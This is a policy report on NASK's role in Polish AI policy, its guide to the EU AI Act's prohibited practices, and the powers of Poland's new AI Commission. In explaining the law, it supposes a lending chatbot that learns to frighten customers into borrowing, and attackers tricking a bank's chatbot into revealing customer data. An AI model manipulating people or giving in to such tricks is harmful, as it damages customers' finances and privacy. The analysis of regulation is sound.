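# NASK's role in Polish AI policy and the implementation of the EU AI Act

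## What is NASK, and what did the EU AI Act require of Poland?

NASK (Naukowa i Akademicka Sieć Komputerowa, the Research and Academic Computer Network) is a Polish national research institute for cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. The Minister of Digital Affairs supervises it. NASK runs the registry of .pl internet addresses and one of Poland's three national teams that respond to computer security incidents. It also researches AI safety.

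The European Union's law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and required every member state to name authorities to supervise AI. Poland already had a state institute with expertise in AI, NASK, but gave supervision to a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission). The AI Systems Act, a Polish law of 3 July 2026, set up the AI Commission to inspect AI systems, handle complaints and impose penalties. NASK advises and assists. It cannot fine a company under the AI Act or order a system off the market, so its influence on Polish AI oversight depends on its expertise and on who asks for its help.

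### Origins and functions

NASK dates from 1991, when Poland was making its first internet connections. The .pl domain had appeared a year earlier, after Western states relaxed their Cold War embargo on technology exports. In *Shaping a Digital Future*, NASK describes its part in this history as "We took Poland online". The chairman of the State Committee for Scientific Research formally founded it as a research and development unit on 14 December 1993.

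NASK's present status as a national research institute comes from a Council of Ministers regulation, Rada Ministrów's *Rozporządzenie Rady Ministrów z dnia 7 czerwca 2017 r* (2017). Besides doing research, such an institute has standing tasks that the government considers especially important for state policy. For NASK these include cybersecurity for public bodies, research on children's safety online, and applying research results in fields such as biometrics, machine learning and artificial intelligence. AI was therefore part of NASK's official remit seven years before the AI Act. The regulation also tasks NASK with preparing opinions and expert reports in the fields it researches, which is the clearest legal basis for any advice it gives the government on AI.

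The .pl registry held about 2.57 million domain names at the start of December 2025. NASK's other long-standing public function is running CSIRT NASK, a computer security incident response team. It takes reports of attacks and security failures, analyses them, warns others who may be exposed and coordinates the response. Poland has three such teams at national level. The Internal Security Agency runs the one for central government, the defence ministry runs the one for the military, and CSIRT NASK covers most of the rest, including local authorities, many companies and private citizens. Its core is CERT Polska, a team within NASK that has handled incidents since 1996. CERT Polska's annual report for 2025 (2026) includes a chapter in which the team's successive heads look back over thirty years.

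On the research side, NASK's *Driving Innovation Through Research* lists 14 specialised departments and three main divisions: one for cybersecurity, one for cloud computing and smart networks, and the AI Safety Research Centre. NASK's public education work includes campaigns against online fraud, cybersecurity training for officials and courses for pensioners. NASK also runs Dyżurnet.pl, where people can report illegal online material.

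Much of NASK's work falls outside research and incident response. It operates a national internet network for schools, develops the electronic document system that public offices use, and certifies the security of IT products under two international agreements. This certification uses skills related to those needed for the checks that the AI Act requires for some AI systems, but it does not make NASK a certifier of AI.

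### What the minister's supervision means in practice

Under the 2010 Act on research institutes, the minister who supervises NASK appoints its director. The minister must also approve the institute's statute, which sets its fields of work and internal organisation. NASK's scientific council, which has 12 members from the staff and 16 from outside, adopted the latest changes to the statute on 9 January 2025. The Minister of Digital Affairs approved them twelve days later in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Decyzja nr 1 Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 21 stycznia 2025 r* (2025).

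NASK's legal status also means that the minister approves its annual accounts, as for other institutes under the 2010 Act, and that the ministry can inspect it. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Decyzja Nr BBKN.WN.0104.138.2026 Ministra Cyfryzacji* (2026) approved the accounts of another such institute, the National Institute of Telecommunications, in June 2026. Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wystąpienie pokontrolne* (2026), a letter of 28 January 2026 to NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, followed an inspection of how NASK carries out its defence duties.

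Under the 2017 regulation, the minister may impose a task on NASK when defence, public security, a natural disaster or an international obligation makes it necessary. He may also commission "other tasks", for which the regulation sets no such condition. The government can also take work away. A regulation by the Council of Ministers ended NASK's development of mObywatel, the state's mobile app for citizens, from 1 April 2022 and required the institute to hand the related property and rights to the Treasury.

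Besides NASK, the digital minister supervises another AI institute, the IDEAS Research Institute, jointly with the defence minister. The two ministers issued its statute in Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zarządzenie nr 9 Ministra Cyfryzacji oraz Ministra Obrony Narodowej* (2025). The institute's activities include expert input to analyses used to shape state policy on AI. NASK's statute lists many activities, but none that specific. Its advisory role is based on the general wording about expert opinions and on whatever the minister commissions.

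NASK may earn its own income, win EU funds and receive state grants. The ministry's list of the grants it awarded in 2025, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Cyfryzacji z dnia 20 kwietnia 2026 r* (2026), includes a general subsidy to NASK of PLN 38.7 million. NASK's grants for named tasks add up to about PLN 430 million, or roughly €100 million, without counting those it shares with partners. More than nine-tenths of this money was therefore for specific tasks. The total leaves out NASK's commercial income and other public funding, and a few of the grants cover two years. As a rough measure of growth, NASK's entire revenue in 2014, when it had 312 employees, was about PLN 106 million.

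The largest grant, PLN 164 million, paid for the schools network. Another PLN 50 million went to a mobile communications system for restricted government information, and PLN 40 million to a cybersecurity centre. Grants to NASK alone for AI work total about PLN 34 million, nearly all of it to expand a laboratory for AI applications. A further PLN 18.5 million went to a consortium of NASK and six other institutions that develops language models for public administration. Judging by these grants, NASK is mainly a cybersecurity and digital infrastructure institute, and AI is one of its smaller lines of work.

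### What the AI Act regulates

Three categories in the AI Act matter most for Poland's arrangements.

A prohibited practice is a use of AI that Article 5 bans. The newest example is "nudification", which means making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this ban and one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

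The ban covers apps built to make such pictures. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Judging whether the safeguards in a given product are adequate requires people who can test them, as well as legal skill.

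High-risk AI systems are legal only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. One group is systems with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as screening job applicants. The other, covered by Annex I, is AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can be used for many different tasks. According to Polskie Radio's *Poland yet to name AI watchdog as EU rules take effect* (2025), providers of these models must give documentation to developers who build on them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act sets maximum fines of €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 per cent for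 other serious violations.

### Who supervises what

The European AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Each country's own authorities deal with most of the AI-based products and services that companies sell or use there.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus moved the boundary between the AI Office and the Polish authority. The AI Office now also has exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore normally supervises a chatbot from the company that trained its model, while the Polish authority supervises a recruitment tool that a Polish firm builds on someone else's model. The Polish authority also supervises AI in medical devices and critical infrastructure, even where one company made both the model and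 the system.

The national authority still has a role in the AI Office's cases. If it has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. The AI Office can ask the authority to carry out an inspection on Polish territory, or use the authority's experts if the authority agrees. A technically weak authority would have little to offer, either when requesting action or when assisting the AI Office.

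Each member state must fill three roles:

- The market surveillance authority inspects AI systems, investigates breaches, handles complaints and applies penalties. In Poland this is the AI Commission.
- The notifying authority approves and monitors the independent organisations that certify high-risk systems before they go on sale. In Poland this is mainly the Minister of Digital Affairs.
- The single point of contact deals with EU institutions and other member states. Poland gave this role to the AI Commission too.

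Article 70 of the AI Act sets conditions on these authorities, and two of them explain much of what Poland did next. The first is independence. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief on the Polish model by the European think tank interface, quotes the requirement that authorities exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The Polish government read this strictly. In the explanatory memorandum to its bill, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, it argued that the Minister of Digital Affairs could not supervise AI systems because the market surveillance authority had to be independent of the government administration. Much the same objection would apply to an institute whose director that minister appoints and whose tasks he commissions. This is an inference from NASK's legal status, but NASK probably could not have met the test without first becoming a different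 kind of body.

The second condition is that an authority has enough permanent staff with a thorough knowledge of AI technology, data and data processing, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, risks to health and safety, and the relevant standards and law. NASK's statute lists AI, data science, cybersecurity and conformity assessment among its research fields, but not fundamental rights or data protection law. According to the memorandum that the Sejm published, the ministry's review found no public institution in Poland that met the AI Act's requirements on both legal status and staff qualifications. NASK comes closest on the technical subjects, which are also the ones where Polish specialists are scarce.

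### The timetable, and how it slipped

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Poland missed the deadline. At the end of that month its bill was still in draft, and the lawyer Maria Dymitruk warned that the European Commission could open infringement proceedings and that companies might wrongly assume the rules did not yet bind them. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the Minister of Digital Affairs, said he was not worried, since many other states were still finishing their own rules, Polskie Radio reported.

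Most other member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. According to interface, only nine of the 27 had formally done so by early 2026. Ten more had draft laws or proposals, and eight had announced nothing. Most of Poland's AI Systems Act took effect on 11 August 2026, a year and nine days after the deadline.

These widespread delays helped change the law. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. The European Parliament and Council cite both delays as reasons for postponing the rules. The European Commission had first proposed a start date that depended on when the standards became available, but the final Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, sets fixed dates.

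| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices, apart from the two added in 2026; duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities; penalties for prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the marking of AI-generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on nudification and AI-generated child sexual abuse material; marking of content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
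| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems, in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in the sensitive uses of Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

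The postponement gives Poland more time in the area where it has the least expertise. The AI Commission can already act on prohibited practices, but until December 2027 it does not have to judge whether a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system is accurate, robust and open to human control. Polish law on high-risk systems is also unfinished. According to the government's memorandum, the bill leaves these systems largely to later legislation, which would involve the authorities responsible for fields such as medicine and transport.

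## What part has NASK played in Poland's AI policy documents and official guidance?

NASK's clearest contribution to Polish AI policy is a guide to the AI Act's prohibited practices, which its experts wrote and the Ministry of Digital Affairs published in September 2024. The national AI strategies came from the government and a working group of experts, and none is a NASK document.

### The 2020 policy and the 2024 proposal

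On 28 December 2020 the Council of Ministers adopted *Polityka dla rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce od roku 2020* (2020) ("Policy for the development of artificial intelligence in Poland from 2020") as resolution 196. The policy aimed to help citizens, companies, researchers and public bodies benefit from AI while protecting human dignity and fair competition. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), whose Polish chapter is by the Warsaw law firm Sołtysiński Kawecki & Szlęzak, highlights three themes in the policy: accountable algorithms in public administration, better access to data, and AI in health care and environmental protection.

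The Council of Ministers gave the minister for digital affairs sole responsibility for carrying out the policy and required a progress report by 1 September each year. That minister supervises NASK, so any work NASK did under the policy would normally have come through the minister, though this is an inference from NASK's legal status.

The second document came from the Working Group on AI (GRAI in Polish), which the ministry set up to advise on how business, government and researchers could make better use of AI. One of its sections dealt with updating the national policy. In December 2024 the group produced a proposal for 2025–2030 with four pillars: human capital, innovation, investment and implementation. According to Chambers, the proposal also covered economic competitiveness and national security, and the group invited further discussion.

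Chambers lists the proposal as a "Policy", which makes it look more official than it was. The proposal did not commit the state to anything, and the government's later draft describes it as recommendations by the group's experts. It is also credited to the group rather than to its members' institutions, so it is not evidence of NASK's influence, even if NASK staff helped write it.

### The draft policy to 2030

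The government's own update is called *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku* ("Policy for the development of artificial intelligence in Poland until 2030"). Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji put a first draft out for consultation in 2025 and followed it with a November version signed by the minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, and his state secretary, Dariusz Standerski.

The November version was still legally a draft, although Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the next edition of the legal guide, treats it as a completed update of the 2020 policy. On 15 April 2026 the ministry published the resolution the government would need to pass, Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku”* (2026), with its number and date left blank. The resolution would repeal the 2020 policy, which stays in force until the Council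 of Ministers adopts the new one. A wider digitalisation strategy, Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026), passed on 9 June 2026, but it is a separate resolution under a different law and does not repeal the 2020 AI policy.

Rada Ministrów's April 2026 *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r* has five goals: a coordinated AI sector, better public skills, AI in public administration, wider use by business, and trustworthy AI. Its targets for 2030 include raising computing power for AI in PLGrid, the national research computing network, from 3 to 40 exaflops. At least 1,000 public bodies would run pilots of PLLuM, the publicly funded Polish language models, and at least 50 companies a year would test products in regulatory sandboxes.

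The draft offers no new money for any of this. In the explanatory memorandum to the draft resolution, the government states that the policy has no direct effect on the state budget and is a framework for later decisions. The minister would coordinate the work and publish a progress report by the end of March each year. PIIT, the Polish chamber of IT and telecommunications companies, had already argued in *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025) that the 2025 consultation draft lacked adequate means of implementation.

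NASK has a small place in the draft's account of Polish AI institutions. A diagram lists it as one of three examples of cooperating research institutes, alongside the information-processing institute OPI and the Łukasiewicz research network, while the ministry, the AI Commission and the IDEAS Research Institute each have their own entry. One table gives IDEAS a target of ten initiatives by 2030 to keep outstanding scientists in Poland. The same table assigns other targets to several ministries but none to NASK.

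Chambers describes IDEAS as operating at NASK, which would make NASK partly responsible for IDEAS's tasks. This appears to be a mistake, since IDEAS has been a separate institute since February 2025.

NASK has a practical stake in the policy through PLLuM, because it belongs to the consortium that develops the models. However, the draft's main passage on PLLuM describes the models as a ministry project created by "Polish scientists" and does not name NASK. The ministry also lists the analyses it drew on, including a report by the Polish Economic Institute and the Working Group's recommendations, but does not credit NASK with any of them.

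### Who wrote the guide to prohibited AI systems?

Chambers' 2025 legal guide credited the September 2024 publication on prohibited AI systems to the ministry and NASK, but the 2026 edition credited it to the ministry alone.

NASK's staff most probably wrote the text of Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Zakazane systemy AI* ("Prohibited AI systems"), with some involvement from ministry officials. The ministry's name is on the cover, but a credit on the contents page reads, in translation, "Material prepared by NASK experts". The ministry's announcement on gov.pl on 17 September 2024 said that experts from both the ministry and NASK had prepared the brochure. The omission of NASK's name from the 2026 edition looks like an editing slip, because the sentence there reads "the Ministry of Digital Affairs an published", with a stray "an" where NASK's name used to follow.

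The ministry presented the guide at an online event on 27 September 2024, four months before the bans took effect. The European Commission had not yet issued its own guidelines. NASK's experts told readers that these were coming and that, until then, the text of the AI Act was the only authoritative source.

The 20-page guide is for companies, officials and the general public. For each of the eight bans then in the Act, NASK's experts set out the legal conditions and describe an imaginary system that would break the rule. They then advise organisations to list the AI systems they use, check whether any fall under a ban, and plan to change or stop using those that do. An early page gives August 2025 and August 2026 as the start dates for the high-risk rules, which is a year too early, but the timeline at the end has the dates that were then in the law.

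### Does manipulation have to be intentional?

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort people's decisions in a way that causes or is likely to cause serious harm. It does not specify whose purpose counts.

NASK's experts read the word "purposefully" as requiring human intent, so that a manipulative or deceptive technique falls under the ban only if the person or company that supplies or uses the system intended it. They considered it enough to show that the system was meant to cause harm, even if no harm had happened.

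The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, approved on 4 February 2025, take a broader approach. NASK published a Polish summary of them later that year. *Wytyczne Komisji Europejskiej w zakresie Aktu o AI* (Zalewska-Czajczyńska and Stachoń, 2025) explains that the ban applies even if neither the provider nor the user intended the AI system to use manipulative or deceptive techniques or to change people's behaviour.

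According to the European Commission, occasional false statements or hallucinations by a chatbot do not break the ban. For the ban to apply, there must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the serious harm. Assessing that link includes considering whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what safeguards it had in place.

The difference matters most for systems that learn their own methods. Suppose a lender trains a chatbot to sell as many loans as possible, and it learns to frighten customers into borrowing. Under NASK's 2024 reading, the lender could reply that nobody had intended the manipulation. Under the European Commission's reading, the authority could still find a breach if customers suffered serious financial harm and the other conditions were met. The Commission's broader reading suits machine learning better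 because developers often do not choose the techniques a system learns in training.

The guide's example of manipulation is also incomplete. In it, a shopping centre plays barely noticeable words such as "buy" and "now" in its music and adapts advertisements to make products seem essential. This illustrates the techniques well but includes no serious harm, which NASK's experts list as a condition. Economic harm can count under the European Commission's guidelines, but an unwanted purchase alone would probably not be serious enough.

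The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines are partly meant to help national authorities enforce the bans, so a company would be unwise to rely on the 2024 guide's narrower view. NASK's 2025 summary gives the Commission's position on manipulation without mentioning that it differs from the 2024 guide's.

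### Emotion recognition at work

The 2024 guide is vague about emotion recognition. NASK's experts explain that the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Their example is a personnel tool that uses cameras and microphones to record employees' facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures. It marks stressed or frustrated employees as less productive, and managers then pass them over for promotion. The European Commission's guidelines would also rule out this tool.

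The guide's page on this ban does not mention that it applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, a voice or a way of moving. The British law firm Lewis Silkin stresses this limit in *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). In practice, the distinction can be subtle. Zalewska-Czajczyńska and Stachoń give the example that the ban covers software that judges an employee's mood from the way they type, but not software that judges it from the content of their written messages.

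The guidelines also exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. But they extend the workplace ban to job applicants and do not count general monitoring of staff stress as a health or safety measure.

The 2024 guide could therefore have led a cautious employer to give up a lawful tool for analysing text. Its list of possible uses is also confusing because it includes advertising research and the questioning of suspects, although the ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education. A company that followed the guide on manipulation, however, might have wrongly thought it was complying with the Act.

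### Other advice

NASK's later publications are less closely tied to the ministry. The 2025 summary of the guidelines carries NASK's name and a note that it was produced "in cooperation with" the ministry. The summary was useful at the time because the guidelines became available in all EU languages only on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Przewodnik po cyberbezpieczeństwie i sztucznej inteligencji* (Adamczyk, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for journalists and online creators, carries a notice that it expresses only its authors' views and not the minister's official position. The 2024 guide has the ministry's name on its cover, so it has a more official standing than either.

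In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs issued a guide to AI for public bodies, *Przewodnik po sztucznej inteligencji dla administracji publicznej*. It covers the basics of AI, the legal and ethical rules, how to introduce AI in practice, and the risks. Chambers credits the guide to the ministry alone, but that is weak evidence that NASK had no part in it, because the same edition of Chambers left NASK out of the credit for the 2024 guide.

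NASK has also helped pass on official information. A September 2024 newsletter with a NASK contact address announced the launch of the guide alongside news about broadband funding and loans for companies. NASK trains officials in cybersecurity, but this is not evidence that it has taught them about the AI Act.

NASK could also influence AI rules through technical standards. The Polish Committee for Standardisation has a technical committee on AI that represents Poland in the European and international groups drafting these standards. According to Chambers, the committee's own work is mainly translating existing international standards. A seat on it would give NASK access to the European drafting work, but few decisions to make at national level.

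There is also little to connect NASK with the AI Fund, for which several government institutions signed a letter of intent in November 2024. Chambers puts the fund's planned size at about PLN 1 billion but does not name the signatories. The draft policy to 2030 describes a council for AI funds that recommends how to direct and coordinate public support for AI projects, but the description does not mention NASK.

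### Influence or participation?

NASK's influence is easy to see only in the 2024 guide. Its experts' interpretation of the bans reached companies and officials under the ministry's name when no official EU guidance existed. But they were explaining a European law that Poland could not change on its own, and the European Commission's guidelines superseded their interpretation of manipulation within about four months.

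The evidence suggests that NASK at most participated in preparing the draft AI policy to 2030. The Ministry of Digital Affairs led the work and, according to its impact assessment, cooperated with ten other ministries. NASK helps carry out the policy through its involvement in PLLuM, but that does not show that it helped shape the policy.

NASK may have had more influence in private, through expert opinions for the minister on matters such as draft laws. Showing that this advice mattered would require a NASK opinion recommending a change and a later draft adopting it. Authors' credits don't reflect private advice, so they may understate NASK's influence on the ministry.

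## Why did Poland create a new AI commission, and what can it ask of NASK?

The Polish government created the AI Commission because it found no existing public body with both the independence and the expertise that the AI Act requires of a supervisor. The AI Commission can ask NASK for incident information, opinions and expert help with inspections. NASK must help with an inspection if asked, but has no vote on the outcome.

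### The case for a new body

In its explanatory memorandum to the bill, the government also explained why it did not divide the job among existing regulators. Each would have needed all the skills that Article 70 of the AI Act requires, and they would have competed for a small pool of experts. The consumer protection, telecommunications and data protection offices had also recently taken on other large duties. Most respondents to a public consultation in April 2024 favoured a new authority, and Spain had already legislated for one.

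The independence requirement ruled out the Minister of Digital Affairs and, by the same logic, probably NASK, which he supervises.

Experts are still scarce, and the AI Commission is one more employer competing for them. NASK is an obvious place for it to recruit.

### How the plan shrank

In September 2025 the plan was for an independent office with 100 staff, costing PLN 448 million over ten years. The Finance Ministry objected. By February 2026 the office had become a unit inside the Digital Ministry, with 70 staff and a cost of PLN 278 million.

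The final law, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), lowers the cost again. It caps the resulting state spending for each year from 2026 to 2035, and the caps total PLN 247.8 million, 45 per cent less than the 2025 plan. Part of this reduction may be due to the late start, as the cap for 2026 is only PLN 9.3 million.

The spending ceiling for 2027 is PLN 23.7 million, and it then rises by 2 or 3 per cent a year. Most of the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, but the 2028 ceiling is less than 2 per cent higher, which leaves almost nothing extra for them. The law does not fix the number of staff. If the plan for 70 still stands, the 2027 ceiling works out at about PLN 340,000 per post, which has to cover pay, equipment and any outside testing. For comparison, the ministry's 2025 grants to NASK alone for AI work came to about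 PLN 34 million.

### Members and powers

The AI Commission's seven members are a chair, two deputies and four people chosen by the regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial markets, broadcasting, and electronic communications. Neither NASK nor the data protection office has a seat.

Under the law published in Dziennik Ustaw, the AI Commission can demand documents and access to computer systems, order a company to remedy a breach, and impose the AI Act's fines. If a system poses a direct risk to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, the Commission can order the operator to stop using it or withdraw it immediately. It can also settle a case, cutting the fine by 20 to 70 per cent if the company ends the breach and discloses everything relevant, or by up to 90 per cent if the company also reported itself. Companies can appeal to the competition and consumer court in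 Warsaw.

The AI Commission also has an advisory role in the area where NASK has had most influence. Ministers must send it their draft laws and policy documents on AI for an opinion. It can also issue general explanations of the AI Act, so work like NASK's 2024 guide is now part of its job.

### The first months

The law's rules on the AI Commission's membership and its cooperation with other bodies took effect on 11 August 2026, and those on inspections, complaints, individual opinions and fines in late October.

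On 4 September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, gave its Speaker and any group of 35 members the right to propose a chair for the commission (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*). In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations called for a public list of candidates and a public hearing. A week after the rule change, the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the Digital Ministry's GovTech department (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*).

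The Senate held the hearing on 15 September. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reports that Krzypkowska wanted the first inspection plan to cover emotion recognition at work, nudification apps and tools that generate child sexual abuse material. The Sejm appointed her three days later. She then named labelling deepfakes as her first priority, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026).

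Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reported that complaints were already arriving by the end of September, about four weeks before the complaints procedure took effect. The home page of the AI Commission (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) has since carried news of its first meeting, the launch of its online services and a call for members of its advisory council. None of these items announces an inspection or a fine. Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026) quoted Krzypkowska as saying in early December that most Polish companies did not understand the AI rules, and that explaining them was one of the AI Commission's tasks.

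The AI Commission may not be able to fill its two deputy posts quickly, because the chair must choose deputies from candidates selected by a panel of five. One panel member must represent the advisory council, which is still recruiting. Without deputies, the AI Commission has five members, which is also its quorum, so a single absence would stop it from taking decisions.

### How independent is it?

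Rzeczpospolita reported that civil society representatives asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence at her hearing. They had good reason to ask, because the digital ministry employs the AI Commission's staff, provides its offices and pays its chair from the ministry's part of the state budget, even though the government had argued that the digital minister could not supervise AI. The minister also decides which deputy takes over if the chair dies or parliament removes her, until parliament appoints a successor. The first chair came straight from the ministry.

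The law in Dziennik Ustaw contains safeguards against this influence. Parliament appoints the chair for five years and can remove her early only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. The members are independent in their work for the AI Commission, and so are ministry staff when they act on its behalf. Only the AI Commission, not the staff, can issue decisions on breaches. According to the government's memorandum, the staff answer to the chair.

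These rules protect the AI Commission's individual decisions better than its capacity to act. The minister cannot lawfully tell the Commission to drop a case, but it would struggle to investigate a difficult one if it could not find outside experts or if the ministry left posts empty. For inspections, the law provides outside help mainly from the police and from bodies under the same minister, including NASK.

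### NASK's routes into the system

The law provides six main ways for NASK to take part. Only the first mentions NASK by name.

| Route | Why NASK qualifies | Must NASK take part? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident information (Articles 20 and 124) | The law names CSIRT NASK | Yes | None specified |
| Advice at meetings (Article 19) | Public body, or employer of experts | No, by invitation | Travel costs only |
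| Individual opinions (Article 12) | State organisation | No stated duty to reply | None specified |
| Advisory council (Article 45) | Research institute | No | Travel costs only |
| Help in inspections (Article 55) | The digital minister supervises it | Yes | Flat fee |
| Best-practice recommendations (Article 102) | Research institute under the minister | If the minister assigns the task | Ministry grant |

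**Incident information.** The AI Commission and Poland's three national incident response teams, including CSIRT NASK, must exchange the information needed to respond to incidents involving cybersecurity or the security of AI systems. Article 124 adds the matching duty to the teams' tasks in the cybersecurity law. When the AI Commission handles a complaint, it may also work with these teams on matters within their remit. If attackers tricked a bank's chatbot into revealing customer data, for example, CSIRT NASK could tell the AI Commission how the attack worked, and the AI Commission could then examine whether the bank or its supplier had broken the AI Act.

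This is NASK's most secure role because it does not depend on an invitation, but it is limited to security incidents. A recruitment tool that discriminates against women may be working exactly as designed, in which case CSIRT NASK would have no security incident to report.

The commission's chair may invite a public body's representative or an individual expert to speak at a meeting, but not to vote. NASK's experts need an invitation to attend, while ministers' representatives do not.

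A company can pay PLN 150 for an individual opinion from the AI Commission on how the AI Act applies to one specific question about a product or plan. The company must describe the facts and give its own view of the law. The AI Commission may consult other state bodies and organisations before it replies, and the wording is broad enough to include NASK. The opinion binds the AI Commission and the kinds of bodies it may consult.

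The AI Commission has 30 days to reply to a company, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the company's own view as the official opinion. The law sets no separate deadline for a body that the AI Commission consults, so a slow answer from NASK could make the AI Commission miss its own. NASK is therefore more useful for quick technical questions, such as whether a product counts as an AI system, than for those that need weeks of testing.

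The Social Council for AI will be an advisory body of 9 to 15 unpaid members, whom the AI Commission chooses for two-year terms. Research institutes such as NASK can nominate candidates under Article 45, as can universities, institutes of the Polish Academy of Sciences, business chambers, trade unions, foundations and several ombudsmen.

The council's opinions do not bind the AI Commission, but the Commission opens proceedings at the council's request. The council can also ask parliament to remove the chair for breaking the conflict-of-interest rules. A NASK nominee would have one of at least nine votes and would have to avoid conflicts of interest, which could be awkward in discussions of the language models that NASK helps to develop.

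The minister may assign supervised research institutes to draft best-practice recommendations on the use of AI, and must then give them a grant for the work. This comes closest to NASK's role in the 2024 guide. The minister, not the AI Commission, decides whether to assign NASK this work and issues the recommendations.

### The regulatory sandbox

Under the law published in Dziennik Ustaw, the AI Commission holds competitions to select projects for supervised testing and runs each sandbox for 6 to 12 months. It can exempt participants from certain duties, such as parts of the documentation, or help them comply. Small and medium-sized companies take part free of charge. Participants can ask for an individual opinion within 90 days of receiving confirmation that they took part, and the AI Commission must issue it within 14 days.

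The sandbox chapter gives a role to the data protection office but not to NASK. NASK could still run a sandbox's technical side if the minister chose to fund it, although the law does not guarantee it that work. Krzypkowska told the Senate hearing that sandboxes should offer a safe technical environment and specialist skills, which small companies often lack, according to Rzeczpospolita. The law allows the AI Commission to supply testing facilities and the minister to provide the infrastructure. It also reserves certain AI programmes and projects funded by the minister for bodies that he controls or supervises.

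### How an inspection with NASK's help would work

Article 55 gives NASK its most important role, although it doesn't name NASK and refers only to bodies that the digital minister controls or supervises. In "particularly justified cases", the AI Commission may ask such a body for help if an inspection cannot go ahead without that help, which the body must then provide. The AI Commission could also ask another supervised institute, such as the National Institute of Telecommunications.

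A call centre might use software that listens to employees and gives each of them a daily "frustration score", which managers use to decide on bonuses. If an employee complained, the AI Commission could suspect that the software breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work.

The AI Commission first authorises an inspector, who must be an employee of its unit in the ministry. It then sends NASK a written request at least seven days before the planned start, or three days in urgent cases. The call centre must also receive at least seven days' notice. Inspections normally take place remotely. If the AI Commission has good reason to suspect harm to safety or fundamental rights, it can order a visit to the premises without notifying the call centre, but it must still give NASK three days' notice.

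The inspector can demand the software's documentation, the scores, relevant emails and access to the system. NASK's experts have no such powers, so they depend on what the inspector obtains. They help establish the facts on matters that need specialist knowledge, including the system's security and its compliance with the AI Act.

Here, the main technical question is whether the software uses employees' voices or only their words, since the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. NASK's experts could play it recordings of an actor reading the same sentences calmly and then angrily. If the scores differ, the software is using the voice. They could also check whether it detects frustration or a physical state such as tiredness, since the ban does not cover physical states. The AI Commission would still have to decide the legal questions, such as whether the employer had a genuine medical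 or safety reason for using the system.

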